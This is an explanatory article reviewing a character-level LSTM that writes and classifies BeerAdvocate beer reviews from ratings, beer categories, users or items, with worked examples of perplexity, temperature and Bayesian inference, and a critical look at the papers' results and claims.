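# Lipton, Vikram and McAuley on generating product reviews with a character-level network

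## What did the authors want to build, and what did they start from?

A character-level network is a neural network that reads and writes text one character at a time, with no built-in list of words. In *Capturing Meaning in Product Reviews with Character-Level Generative Text Models*, Lipton, McAuley and Vikram (2015) trained such a network on beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate so that it could write new reviews for a given rating or type of beer, such as a five-star review or a review of a stout. The same network can also estimate the rating or type of beer from the text of a review. The project grew out of research on recommender systems, the software that shops and websites use to suggest products to customers. Other researchers did most of the studies of machine-written reviews as a means of fraud.

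Zachary Lipton, Sharad Vikram and Julian McAuley all worked in the computer science department of the University of California, San Diego. Lipton was a doctoral student funded by the university's biomedical informatics division, and had been an intern at Microsoft Research and Amazon. McAuley supplied the beer reviews, which he had gathered with Jure Leskovec at Stanford for a study of how people's tastes change as they gain experience.

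### A recommender that writes

A recommender system usually produces a number, such as a predicted rating or the chance of a purchase. From a prediction of four stars, a drinker can learn that she will probably like a beer, but not why. Lipton and colleagues thought that keen users would want to know "what precisely their impression of an item is expected to be". Other people's reviews answer part of that question, but a popular product has far too many to read, especially for someone who cares about one unusual feature. The researchers therefore wanted a system that could write the description itself and also go from an abstract description back to a product. In *Deep Learning Transcends the Bag of Words*, a December 2015 article for the data-science website KDnuggets, Lipton described the goal as composing the review that a given user would most likely leave for a given beer, even one the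 user has never tried.

The first version of the paper, dated 11 November 2015, did not go nearly this far. Its networks took either a star rating or one of five beer categories as their instruction, and the authors said the next step was to add individual users and items. The fifth version, dated 7 April 2016, added both. Its new title, *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews*, came from the authors' name for their design, the generative concatenative network (GCN). This design attaches the instruction to every character the network reads.

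Recommendation motivated the 2015 project, but the network did not choose products for anybody, even when it took users and items as inputs. Someone had to supply the user and the beer, and the network wrote the review. In a later paper with Jianmo Ni, *Estimating Reactions and Recommending Products with Generative Models of Reviews* (Ni, Lipton and colleagues, 2017), the three authors acknowledged that the earlier work did not consider recommendation problems, and they joined the review generator to a system that ranks products.

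### The beer reviews

Lipton and colleagues counted 1,586,614 reviews of 66,051 items by 33,387 users. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013), the original study, reports the same numbers of users and items but 1,586,259 ratings, which is 355 fewer and too small a difference to matter here. According to SNAP, Stanford's public collection of datasets, the reviews run from January 1998 to November 2011 and have a median length of 126 words. Each review comes with the beer's category and five numerical ratings, for appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression.

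These data are attractive partly because the same people write many reviews. The average BeerAdvocate user contributed about 48. In the Amazon fine-food data that McAuley and Leskovec gathered for the same study, the average is below three, which is hardly enough to learn a person's taste, let alone their prose style. Activity on BeerAdvocate was uneven, though, and only 4,787 users, about one in seven, wrote more than 50 reviews. For their work on ratings, the authors selected 250,000 reviews and favoured the most active users and the most popular beers, so their results describe the best-documented part of the site. For their work on categories, they took 30,000 reviews from each of five beer styles: American IPA, Russian Imperial Stout, American Porter, Fruit/Vegetable Beer and American Adjunct Lager. In both cases they kept back a tenth of the reviews for testing.

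Beer reviewers also follow a customary order. They describe how the beer looks in the glass, then its smell, taste and mouthfeel (body and carbonation), and finally its "drinkability", meaning roughly how gladly they would have another. Some label the parts A, S, T, M and D, some write the headings out in full, and some use no headings. All of these layouts appear in the network's output, and it can only have learned them from the reviews. The differences in layout help to tell one writer from another. The fixed order gives a network a lot of regularity to learn, and probably makes a passable beer review easier to produce than a passable essay.

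### Predicting the next character

The network at the centre of the project is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. In its simplest form the update is

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the current character in numerical form and hₜ₋₁ is the state from the previous step. W, U and b are the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, and the function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Another set of weights turns the new state into a score for each character that could come next.

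Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained the training with the word "hello" and an alphabet of only four letters. The network must predict "e" after "h", "l" after "he", "l" again after "hel", and "o" after "hell". In the last two cases the current letter is the same but the right answer is different, so the network can succeed only if its state preserves something of what came before. At the first step, his example network reads "h" and gives scores of 1.0 to "h", 2.2 to "e", −3.0 to "l" and 4.1 to "o". A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. This gives "o" a probability of about 84%, and the correct letter, "e", only about 13%. The training program works out which way to adjust every weight so that the score of "e" rises, perhaps from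 2.2 to 2.3, and the others fall. It repeats this for each character in the collection of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is always the next character in the text.

The program uses the same network to generate text. It feeds in a starting character, gets the probabilities for the next one, draws a character at random according to those probabilities, and feeds that character back in. Repeating this produces text of any length.

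For a long time, RNNs had trouble learning to use information from many steps earlier. For an RNN to learn that an early character matters to a much later one, the training signal has to travel back through every step in between, and it usually shrinks on the way. If each step preserved 90% of it, about 0.003% would remain after a hundred steps. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) wrote that this difficulty had led researchers to nearly abandon RNNs. They got around it with a more powerful training method and a modified RNN, but training took five days on eight graphics processors.

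Lipton and his co-authors used another remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had introduced in 1997. An LSTM is a type of RNN whose memory cells have gates, each a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

sₜ = fₜ · sₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ  
hₜ = oₜ · tanh(sₜ)

The cell stores a value s, and g is the new candidate value. The forget gate f sets how much of s is kept, the input gate i sets how much of g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the stored value the rest of the network receives. When f is 1 and i is 0, s stays unchanged for as many steps as necessary. For example, a cell could store the fact that the review is in the section on smell until the next heading arrives.

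Generating text character by character was not new in November 2015. In the KDnuggets article, Lipton credited Sutskever with pioneering the method and Karpathy with bringing it to a mass audience. Karpathy had published his tutorial on 21 May 2015, with free code and samples of imitation Shakespeare. Thomas (2025) recalled in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* that the tutorial went viral, and returned to it to learn what people had used before Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Gwern trained a character-level RNN on books by different authors in 2015 and a Transformer on poetry in 2019, and found the Transformer's verse much better.

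### Temperature

When the program draws the next character it can follow the network's probabilities as they stand or exaggerate them. The setting that controls this is the temperature, T. The program divides every score by T before it applies softmax:

P(character i) = exp(scoreᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, so "o" in Karpathy's example stays at 84%. At T = 0.5 it rises to about 98%, and at T = 0.1 the program will almost never choose anything else. Low temperatures therefore produce safe, repetitive text, while high ones produce more varied text with more mistakes.

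The samples in the appendix to the first version of the beer paper show the effect of temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the reviews for one, five and ten stars (the site has no ten-star rating) all open with "Poured from a 12 oz. bottle into a pint glass." The ten-star review then includes "I could drink this all day and drink all day" twice in a row. At 1.0, misspellings appear, as in "Carob is conceing the whole tongue", and the reviews become less coherent. One five-star review mentions an IPA, a Belgian pale, an imperial stout and a winter warmer, apparently all to describe the same beer. Lipton and colleagues used 0.5 for their samples by beer category.

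### Likelihood and perplexity

A network that can predict the next character can also score a text written by someone else. The likelihood of a text is the probability that the network gives to the whole text, calculated by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive character. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.1 to "a" as the first letter, 0.2 to "l" after "a", and 0.4 to "e" after "al". The likelihood of "ale" is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008.

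Longer texts have lower likelihoods because more probabilities are multiplied together, so comparing texts of different lengths requires a per-character measure such as perplexity. For a text of N characters, perplexity is the Nth root of 1 divided by the likelihood. For "ale" that is the cube root of 125, which is 5. This means the network's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely characters. If a better network gave each of the three letters a probability of 0.5, the likelihood would be 0.125 and the perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

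Sutskever and colleagues used an alphabet of 86 characters, so guessing at random would have had a perplexity of 86. One of their networks reached the equivalent of about 2.9 on a collection of machine-learning papers. Even good networks assign minute likelihoods to whole reviews. A review of 126 words has roughly 700 characters, and at a perplexity of 2 its likelihood would begin with some 210 zeros after the decimal point. Because these numbers are so small, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

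### Why characters and not words

Most systems that generated text to order in 2015 worked with words. A word-level network needs a fixed vocabulary and a separate output score for each entry, so the computation it needs grows with the size of the vocabulary. The BeerAdvocate data contain over 60,000 distinct product names, in addition to ordinary English, brewing jargon, slang and misspellings. Lipton noted in the KDnuggets article that training a translation system with 60,000 output words took four graphics processors. The designer of a word-level system must also decide how to handle words outside the vocabulary, such as the name of a newly launched beer. A character-level network scores only the characters in its alphabet, and it can read or write names that were not in its training data.

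A character-level network has to learn spelling from scratch, however, so it produces some garbled words at high temperature. It was also unclear whether working without words improved prediction. Sutskever and colleagues had beaten the best earlier single method that worked purely with characters, but they did worse than the best systems with explicit knowledge of words.

A more serious obstacle for a recommender was that the character-level networks of Sutskever and Karpathy offered no way to specify what to write. They generated text like their training text, on whatever subject came up, and Lipton wondered when anyone would have a practical use for a passage resembling a random piece of Shakespeare. Word-level systems could be given an input to follow, such as a photograph to caption, but they typically received it only at the start and generated fewer than ten words before its influence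 faded. A beer review generated character by character would have to stay consistent with its star rating for hundreds of steps.

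## How does the network write a review to order, and how good are the reviews?

In 2015 the usual way to make a recurrent network write about something specific was the encoder-decoder, a pair of networks from machine translation research. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used one LSTM, the encoder, to turn an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. A second LSTM, the decoder, took those numbers as its initial state and wrote the French translation. For beer reviews, the encoder would process the star rating or the beer, and the decoder would write the review.

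### Why the instruction fades

An encoder-decoder would give its decoder the rating only once, at the start of the review, and the decoder's internal state would then have to preserve it for the whole review, typically about 700 characters. An LSTM can learn to hold a value that long, but only if the training signal reaches back far enough. Lipton and colleagues trained on segments of 200 characters, so the correction for a mistake at character 500 could not reach the start of the review.

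The evidence from translation was mixed. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) found that the quality of encoder-decoder translations fell rapidly as sentences got longer. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le did not see this drop when they fed in the source sentence backwards, which put its first words close to their translations. But their French training sentences averaged about 29 words, and a 700-character review takes about 24 times as many steps.

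A year after the first beer paper, Tang, Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Context-aware Natural Language Generation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). They built two word-level generators for Amazon and TripAdvisor reviews. One received the product and rating only as its initial state, and the other also had a connection from them to every word. On hotel reviews, a network given neither had a perplexity of 23.6. This fell only to 23.1 when the product and rating were supplied at the start, but to 21.2 with the connection to every word. The connection helped more in longer reviews. These results support keeping the instruction available throughout, but they don't test the beer network's way of doing so, because the connection ran to the network's output through a gate.

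Repeating an input at every step can also do harm. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) generated captions for photographs in *Show and Tell* and got worse results when they supplied the image at every step. The network exploited noise in the image and overfitted, learning accidental details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. A star rating is a single number, so it gives the network little opportunity to overfit, but a label for each of thousands of beers gives it more.

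### Attaching the instruction to every character

The generative concatenative network repeats the instruction, which the researchers call the auxiliary input, at every step:

x′(t) = [x_char(t); x_aux]

Here x_char(t) is the current character as a list of numbers, x_aux is the auxiliary input, and the semicolon means that one list follows the other. Suppose the alphabet has 100 characters. The letter "c" is then a list of 100 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in the position for "c". Five beer categories add five numbers, with a 1 for the chosen category, so the network reads 105 numbers at each step. When the next character arrives, the first 100 change and the last five stay the same. A rating adds only one number, which Lipton and colleagues scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With labels for 1,000 users and 3,000 beers instead, the network would read 4,100 numbers at each step.

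To generate a review, the program keeps x_aux fixed and attaches it to each character it samples. Lipton and his co-authors compared the network to a person asked to speak at length, who may ramble after only hearing the topic but can stay on the subject more easily with the object in view. Because the rating comes with every character, the network can use its memory to keep track of the text instead of the rating.

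In terms of the simple RNN, the update becomes

hₜ = tanh(W x_char(t) + V x_aux + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where V holds the new weights. Since x_aux stays the same throughout a review, so does V x_aux, and it can be added to the constant b once, at the start. Jaech and Ostendorf (2017), in *Low-Rank RNN Adaptation for Context-Aware Language Modeling*, used this equivalence to show how limited the method is. The auxiliary input shifts the network's constants, but the weights that govern how one state leads to the next are the same for every beer and every user. Jaech and Ostendorf let the auxiliary input change those weights too, and got lower perplexity than simple attachment on all six of their datasets, though often by a small margin.

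In the equation, the rating multiplies one fixed list of shifts, so the researchers could also request reviews with zero or ten stars. A more extreme rating pushes further in the same direction. If one star is −1 and five stars are +1, ten stars would be 3.5. The network had no training examples with such ratings, and nothing ensures that the text remains sensible.

### Training and weight transplantation

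The network has two layers of 1,024 LSTM cells. Lipton and colleagues joined all the training reviews into one long string, marking the start and end of each review. They cut the string into segments of 200 characters and processed 256 segments at a time. The LSTM's state carried over from each segment to the next, so the network could use information from earlier in a review even though the training signal stopped at the segment boundary.

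Networks with an auxiliary input were considerably harder to train than ordinary character-level networks. The researchers therefore first trained a network without one until it stopped improving, then copied its weights into the larger network and set the new weights, V, to zero. Starting V at zero works because the copied weights already make the cells different from one another. If every weight in a fresh network started at zero, all the cells would receive the same corrections and remain identical. This procedure, which the researchers call weight transplantation, saved days of repeated training.

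Lipton and colleagues wrote that transplantation guarantees "a strictly lower loss than a character model", where loss is the prediction error that training tries to reduce. That claim is too strong. With the new weights V at zero, V x_aux is zero whatever the rating or beer, so the new network makes exactly the same predictions as the old one and has the same loss. The larger network's best setting can't do worse on the training data, because V = 0 is always available, but training may not find that setting. The loss jumped immediately after transplantation, then soon came down again. The researchers suspected the high learning rate, which they had chosen so that the new weights would grow quickly. There is no guarantee for reviews outside the training data, because a network can use its extra weights to overfit.

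### What the reviews look like

In the 2016 version of the paper, Lipton and colleagues show a real review of Shock Top, a wheat beer, by the user Mosstrooper next to one the network generated for the same user and beer. The generated review follows the site's usual order, but it names a brewery that does not make Shock Top. The beer's label makes some characters more likely than others. It does not give the network a list of facts about the beer, so a brewery's name that is common in the training data can appear wherever a brewery's name would fit.

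The five-star sample from the first version is positive. It includes the phrase "would love to try this one again and again", and describes colour, aroma, taste, mouthfeel and drinkability without a spelling mistake. But it is very repetitive. The aroma is "of coffee, chocolate, and coffee", and the taste is of roasted malts and then the same three items again. The finish has "a light bitterness and a light bitterness", and is first slightly sweet and smooth, then slightly bitter and dry. Each phrase follows plausibly from the few words before it, but the network hasn't kept track of what the review has already covered.

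The sample for the fruit and vegetable category opens by thanking "Mikeygrootia", a user who does not exist in the data, for the chance to try the beer. The network had evidently learned that reviewers thank one another, and it generated a believable username. The rest of the review mentions apple, lemon peel and a sweet berry flavour, as the category requires, but also "some corn and grain", which would suit a cheap lager better.

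The network controls the rating less reliably than the five-star sample suggests. At a temperature of 0.5, a zero-star review calls the taste weak and watery but ends, "Not a bad beer, but not great." A one-star review at a temperature of 1.0 describes its beer as "too shabby and enjoyable". The sample for American Adjunct Lager says the reviewer doesn't know why they would drink the beer again, then calls it very good for a hot day.

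The authors called the reviews convincing, but they neither asked readers to judge them nor measured how often the network contradicted itself or got a beer wrong. Their claim therefore rests on examples they selected, though they included flawed ones. Tang and colleagues did have human judges evaluate their own generated reviews in 2016.

### What perplexity adds

The 2016 version also reports how well each network predicted the characters of real reviews outside the training data. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each review and gave both the mean and the median:

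| Auxiliary input | Median perplexity | Mean perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| User and item | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| User | 2.03 | 2.26 |
| Rating | 2.07 | 2.94 |
| Item | 2.17 | 4.48 |
| None | 2.22 | 4.23 |

The medians better represent a typical review, because a few outliers distort the means. If 99 reviews had a perplexity of 2.2 and one had a perplexity of 205, the mean would be about 4.2.

Every kind of auxiliary input lowers the median perplexity, but not by much. Even the user and item together lower it by only 11%. Most characters in a review depend on spelling and grammar: after "carbonatio", the next letter is "n" for any beer and any rating. The network can also infer much of the auxiliary information from the earlier text. A few lines about roasted malt and chocolate suggest a stout or porter without any label. In *Improving Context Aware Language Models*, Jaech and Ostendorf (2017)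 offered this explanation for why labelling tweets by language improved perplexity by less than 5%. A network without the labels could apparently work out the language early in the tweet and adjust its predictions.

A fall in perplexity from 2.22 to 1.98 is a small change per character, but over a 700-character review it multiplies the likelihood of the whole text by roughly 10³⁵. This is why the same network can be useful as a classifier even though its perplexity changes little.

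The network with item labels has a better median than the network with no auxiliary input, but a worse mean. It must have done better on ordinary reviews and worse on some that were already hard to predict. Overfitting is a likely reason, as with the captions of Vinyals and colleagues. The network can learn to associate a beer's label with the habits of the few people who reviewed it. Lipton, Vikram and McAuley did not test this, and a handful of reviews could account for the whole difference. The result does show that although transplantation started the item network at the same performance as its predecessor, it did not prevent a worse mean on new text.

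Of the single inputs, knowing the author helps most. An author's habits affect the whole review, including its headings, abbreviations, capital letters and length, and many of them matter from the first character, before the text has revealed anything. The beer mainly affects the descriptive words, and reviewers use much the same vocabulary for every beer. Knowing the author also brings the mean down to 2.26, close to the median, so it must have removed most of the extreme cases. The hardest reviews probably came from people with unusual but consistent habits, such as a peculiar layout.

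Other data support this reading. In *Learning to Generate Product Reviews from Attributes*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2017) tried to match a real Amazon book review by copying another with the same rating. They scored the match with BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Copying a review of the same book scored 1.53, and copying one by the same user scored 3.61. The product matters more, however, when the products in a dataset differ more. Tang and colleagues found the product more informative than the rating on Amazon and TripAdvisor, while in the beer data the rating helped more than the item.

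Perplexity doesn't measure how good the generated reviews are. In the perplexity test, the network predicts each character from the real text before it, but when it generates a review, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. It can therefore predict the next character of a human review very well and still write a list that repeats an item, such as coffee, chocolate and coffee.

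### From labels to learned tastes

Labels for individual users and beers also become unwieldy on a large site. Each user or beer needs its own input number, which adds 4,096 weights to the first layer because each of the 1,024 cells uses it in four calculations. In the example with 1,000 users and 3,000 beers, the labels alone would require over 16 million weights, more than the rest of the network.

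Ni and colleagues replaced the labels with learned factors, short lists of numbers that summarise a user's preferences or a product's properties. They used eight numbers for each user and eight for each product, so the network received only 16 extra numbers per character, however many users and products there were. The same factors went into a recommender, which estimated how likely a user was to choose a product by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the results, and combining the sum with information from earlier reviews. They trained the recommender and the review generator together, so a user's factors had to help predict both what the person chose and how they wrote.

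They compared the combined system with two standard recommenders, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) and Generalized Matrix Factorization (GMF). For each user, they withheld a product the user had chosen and checked whether it appeared among the system's top ten recommendations. The hit rate is the share of cases in which it did. In the "subset" tests, the recommender learned only from choices for which it also had a review. In the "wholeset" tests, it learned from many more choices but no additional reviews.

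| Data | Setting | BPR | GMF | Combined system |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeerAdvocate | Subset | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.613 |
| BeerAdvocate | Wholeset | 0.752 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| Amazon electronics | Subset | 0.375 | 0.428 | 0.459 |
| Amazon electronics | Wholeset | 0.494 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Yelp | Subset | 0.641 | 0.660 | 0.679 |
| Yelp | Wholeset | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.847 |

The combined system outperformed the other two in every comparison. On beer and electronics, its lead was larger when there were fewer choices to learn from, where one would expect review text to be most useful. But the experiment does not show that learning to write reviews caused the improvement, because the combined system also received numerical summaries of the words in each user's and each product's earlier reviews, and the other two did not. Ni and colleagues did not report a version with those summaries but without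 the generator.

The network achieved a modest improvement in perplexity on BeerAdvocate, scoring 2.318 against 2.370 for a character-level network with no auxiliary input, a reduction of about 2%. The paper prints a real review of the beer Yakima Glory by the user Halcyondays next to a synthetic one. The synthetic review matches his lettered headings, the dark brown colour and the lukewarm verdict, but it calls the beer's body medium and slightly thin, whereas he found it full. It also describes the sweetness as "overpowering, but not overwhelming". The authors also generated reviews for people who had none in the training set, relying on what those people had chosen. One of these, for a rating of 1.5, begins "I don't like this beer" and ends by calling it a good beer to drink.

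Dong and colleagues instead gave their word-level network the user, product and rating at the start, as in an encoder-decoder, and let it use them again through attention. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) had introduced this technique so that a translation system would not have to encode a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers. Before each word, the network computed weights for the user, the product and the rating, which added up to 1, and mixed the three inputs in those proportions. The GCN supplies the same input at every step, whereas attention can give more weight to the rating for "didn't like" and to the product for "characters".

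Attention raised the BLEU-4 score from 4.51 to 5.03. Two graduate students judged whether samples of the generated reviews were positive or negative, and their judgments matched the requested rating 93% of the time with attention and 89% without it. But Dong and colleagues had removed all reviews longer than 60 words, so their results don't show whether attention would keep a beer review coherent for 700 characters.

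Current language models also rely on attention, but they usually need no special input for the user or the rating. The instruction is ordinary text in the prompt, and the model can refer back to it throughout the review. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) used a prompt that listed products in a table and directed the model to match the tone to the star rating, vary the length and add some spelling mistakes.

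## How well can the same network classify reviews?

The network generates a review from a label, such as an author, a beer or a rating. Lipton and colleagues also used it to classify reviews, without further training, by trying each label in turn and choosing the one that made the review most likely. They call this running the model in reverse, and they used it mainly to check what the generator had learned. Real reviews have known authors and ratings, so this check is less subjective than judging whether a generated sample sounds like a five-star review.

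### Running in reverse

Let u be a possible label, say an author, and let y₁, y₂, …, y_N be the characters of the review. The network gives P(review | u), the likelihood of the text if u wrote it. To identify the author we need P(u | review), the probability that u is the author given the text. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(u | review) = P(review | u) × P(u) / P(review)

P(u) is the prior, the probability of author u before anyone looks at the text, such as u's share of all the reviews. P(review) is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which of them comes first. Working in logarithms, the program therefore chooses the u that maximises

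Σₜ log P(yₜ | u, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + log P(u)

If every label is equally common, log P(u) is also the same for all of them and drops out.

Suppose a fragment of a review consists of a capital T, a colon and a space, which some reviewers use as the heading for taste. The network gives the three characters probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 when set to author A, who often uses such headings, and 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9 when set to author B. The likelihoods are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 for A and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.027 for B. With equal priors, the probability that A wrote the fragment is 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.027), or about 0.94. Most of the evidence comes from the letter T, which is ten times as likely under A. The space provides no evidence because it is equally likely under both. If B had written 15 times as many reviews as A and the priors reflected this, A and B would be equally likely to have written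 the fragment.

If a label makes each character of a 700-character review 1% more likely on average, it makes the whole review about 1,000 times as likely. Small, systematic errors in the network's predictions accumulate in the same way.

The method is also slow, because the network has to process the entire review once for each candidate. Choosing among five beer categories takes five runs, while identifying an author takes about 1,000, or some 700,000 character predictions for a typical review.

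Naive Bayes spam filters already compared a message's likelihood under each label, though they treated its words as independent. Sutskever's group had used a character-level network's likelihoods to put scrambled sentences back in order. Lipton and colleagues believed they were the first to infer labels from such a network's likelihoods.

### Results against a simple classifier

The researchers compared the network with a tf-idf n-gram classifier, which counts words and short phrases, gives less weight to those that appear in many reviews, and adds up the evidence each one provides for each label. Theirs used the 10,000 most common words and phrases. They trained it to predict the label directly, whereas they trained the network to predict the next character.

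| Task | Network in reverse | tf-idf n-gram classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Author | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| Item (the particular beer) | 12.8% | 24.3% |
| Beer category | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Positive or negative | 78.7% | 91.7% |

The author result is the best of the four. With about 1,000 candidates, random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. Yet the network beat the simple classifier by only six reviews in a thousand. BeerAdvocate's regular reviewers evidently write so distinctively that counting their favourite phrases is enough to recognise them. The result confirms that the author label strongly affects the network's predictions, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything about style that phrase counts miss.

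The network identified individual beers correctly about half as often as the simple classifier. The task was hard because there were thousands of beers to choose from and reviews of two similar stouts can be nearly interchangeable, but both did far better than chance. The best clue is often a name, such as the brewery's, and a classifier that counts phrases can give that name a very large weight. The network adds up evidence from every character, including hundreds that have little to do with the beer. Its low score also fits its generated review of Shock Top, which named the wrong brewery.

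The paper's text reports 89.9% accuracy in classifying reviews by beer category, but its table of results shows 4,447 correct answers out of 5,000, which is 88.9%. The text also says that accuracy rises to 94.7% if stouts and porters count as one category. That figure agrees with the table, so 89.9% is probably an error. The first version of the paper reported 83.0%.

Slightly more than half of the network's mistakes (291 of 553) came from confusing Russian Imperial Stout with American Porter. Lipton and colleagues found this unsurprising because they regard stout as a type of porter. When the two categories were merged, the simple classifier was still more accurate than the network, at 96.5%. The network also classified 50 of the 1,000 lagers as fruit or vegetable beers, compared with 16 for the simple classifier. The network's generated review of a fruit beer had mixed up the same two styles.

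### Why the sentiment model leans positive

The sentiment test used 500 positive reviews, with four stars or more, and 500 negative ones, with two stars or fewer. It left out the reviews in between, which are presumably the hardest to classify. The network correctly classified 493 of the positive reviews but only 294 of the negative ones, and labelled the other 206 (41%) as positive.

The paper reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88 for classifying reviews as positive or negative. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen positive review gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a review's score is its log-likelihood under a high rating minus its log-likelihood under a low one, and the program classifies reviews that score above zero as positive. If two positive reviews score 9 and 7, and two negative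 ones score 3 and −2, the AUC is 1. But the accuracy is only 75%, because the program misclassifies the negative review that scores 3. A cutoff of 5 would have classified all four correctly.

The beer network seems to have had a similar problem. It ranked the reviews fairly well but put the cutoff in the wrong place. One possible cause is a shortage of harsh reviews in its training data. If the network predicted text 1% less well when given a low rating, a typical review would start with odds of 1,000 to one in favour of the positive label. A better cutoff might have raised the accuracy, though an AUC of 0.88 means the network ranked about 12% of the pairs the wrong way round.

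The comparison in the table also gives the simple classifier an advantage. It reached 91.7% after training on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Without that balancing it scored 77.3%, slightly below the network, which was also trained without it. According to the printed table, the unbalanced version made the opposite mistake and called 191 of the 500 positive reviews negative. That would be odd if most of its training reviews were positive, as they are on many review sites, so the table's labels may be swapped.

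### One character at a time

The likelihood gains one factor with each character, so the program can update its classification after every letter. Lipton and colleagues plotted the most likely rating, or the probability of each category, as the network processed sentences from unseen reviews. In one plot, the inferred rating drops at the "f" of "awful", because until then the word could have become "awesome". In another, lager is already the most likely category by the "d" of "Budweiser". A similar plot by Jeffrey Elman in 1990 showed a tiny network's prediction errors letter by letter, with peaks at the beginnings of words.

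The researchers also plotted the likelihood of complete sentences against ratings in steps of a tenth of a star. The likelihood of "Mindblowing experience" rose steadily with the rating, while that of "not the best, not the worst" peaked in the middle. These curves are useful because nothing in the network's design forces the likelihood to change smoothly from one rating to the next.

The negation test uses the same kind of plot for four short phrases. Negation is a reasonable test because the effect of "not" depends on what follows: it makes "good" worse and "bad" better. A classifier that adds one score for "not" and another for "good" can't represent this. The plots show that the network can do better, at least on these examples, but they give no error rate. Even a network that got half of all negated phrases right would get four out of four about 6% of the time, and the authors chose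 the phrases themselves. Short phrases also don't distinguish the network from an n-gram classifier, which can treat "not good" as a single item with its own weight. A harder test would put several words between the negation and the adjective, as in "I can't say that I found this one good".

### "Understands" and "remarkable accuracy"

Lipton, Vikram and McAuley describe their classification results as having "remarkable accuracy" and say that the model "understands nonlinear dynamics of negation". The first description suits the results on the author task, at least compared with guessing, but not the method as a whole, which missed two in five negative reviews and identified one beer in eight.

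Lipton and colleagues acknowledged that the network did not beat the best classifiers, but pointed out that they had never trained it to classify. This is a fair explanation, since the network also has to learn spelling and grammar, while a classifier can concentrate on the differences between labels. It also makes the scores more interesting as evidence about the generator. Someone who wants to sort reviews would still do better with the simple classifier, which also takes much less computation to run.

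"Understands" is harder to defend, since the evidence for it is four phrases. Lipton later criticised this kind of language in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018). He and Steinhardt objected to technical terms whose everyday meanings suggest things nobody has argued for, such as "reading comprehension", "curiosity" and "thought vectors". They also complained that "language understanding", once a grand challenge, had come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets.

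The essay does cite the beer paper for a different fault, with Lipton writing that he had been wrong to call the network a "generative model". Traditionally, a generative model gives the probability of the data, or of the data and labels together, while a discriminative model gives the probability of an output for a given input. The beer network is discriminative in this sense because it takes a rating as input and gives the probability of a text as output. Lipton and Steinhardt kept the admission in *Research for Practice*, the magazine version of the essay, but no longer cited the beer paper beside it.

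Lipton was arguably too critical of his own work. When the network is used in reverse, to predict a rating from a review, the review is the data and the rating is the label. Multiplying the likelihood of the review given the rating by the prior probability of the rating gives their joint probability, which is what a generative classifier traditionally computes.

### The sentiment unit

The beer network received the rating with every character. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), at OpenAI, found that a character-level network could learn to track sentiment without any ratings. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a type of LSTM with 4,096 units on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The network read bytes, which are the same as characters in ordinary English text, and training took about a month on four graphics processors. McAuley had helped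 to gather the reviews, but the paper does not cite his work with Lipton and Vikram, so the shared data are not evidence that his work influenced theirs.

The researchers fed labelled reviews through the finished network and trained a simple classifier on the final values of its units. One unit's value was usually high after a positive film review and low after a negative one. A single cutoff on that value correctly classified 92.30% of reviews from the film site IMDB, compared with 92.88% when the classifier used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at +1 during generation, the network produced mostly positive reviews. Holding it at −1 produced mostly negative ones, though some still contained praise, such as "Great little item."

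This supports the idea that a network can infer much of the auxiliary input from the text. Whether a reviewer is happy affects which words come next, so tracking this improves the predictions. Simple classifiers remained competitive here too. On a large set of Yelp reviews, Radford and colleagues reached 95.22% accuracy, while a linear classifier that used phrases of up to five words reached 95.64%.

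Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment unit and found that classification hardly suffered and sometimes improved. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units could do better than one using the sentiment unit alone. The unit was therefore enough for good classification but not necessary, because other units carried much of the same information.

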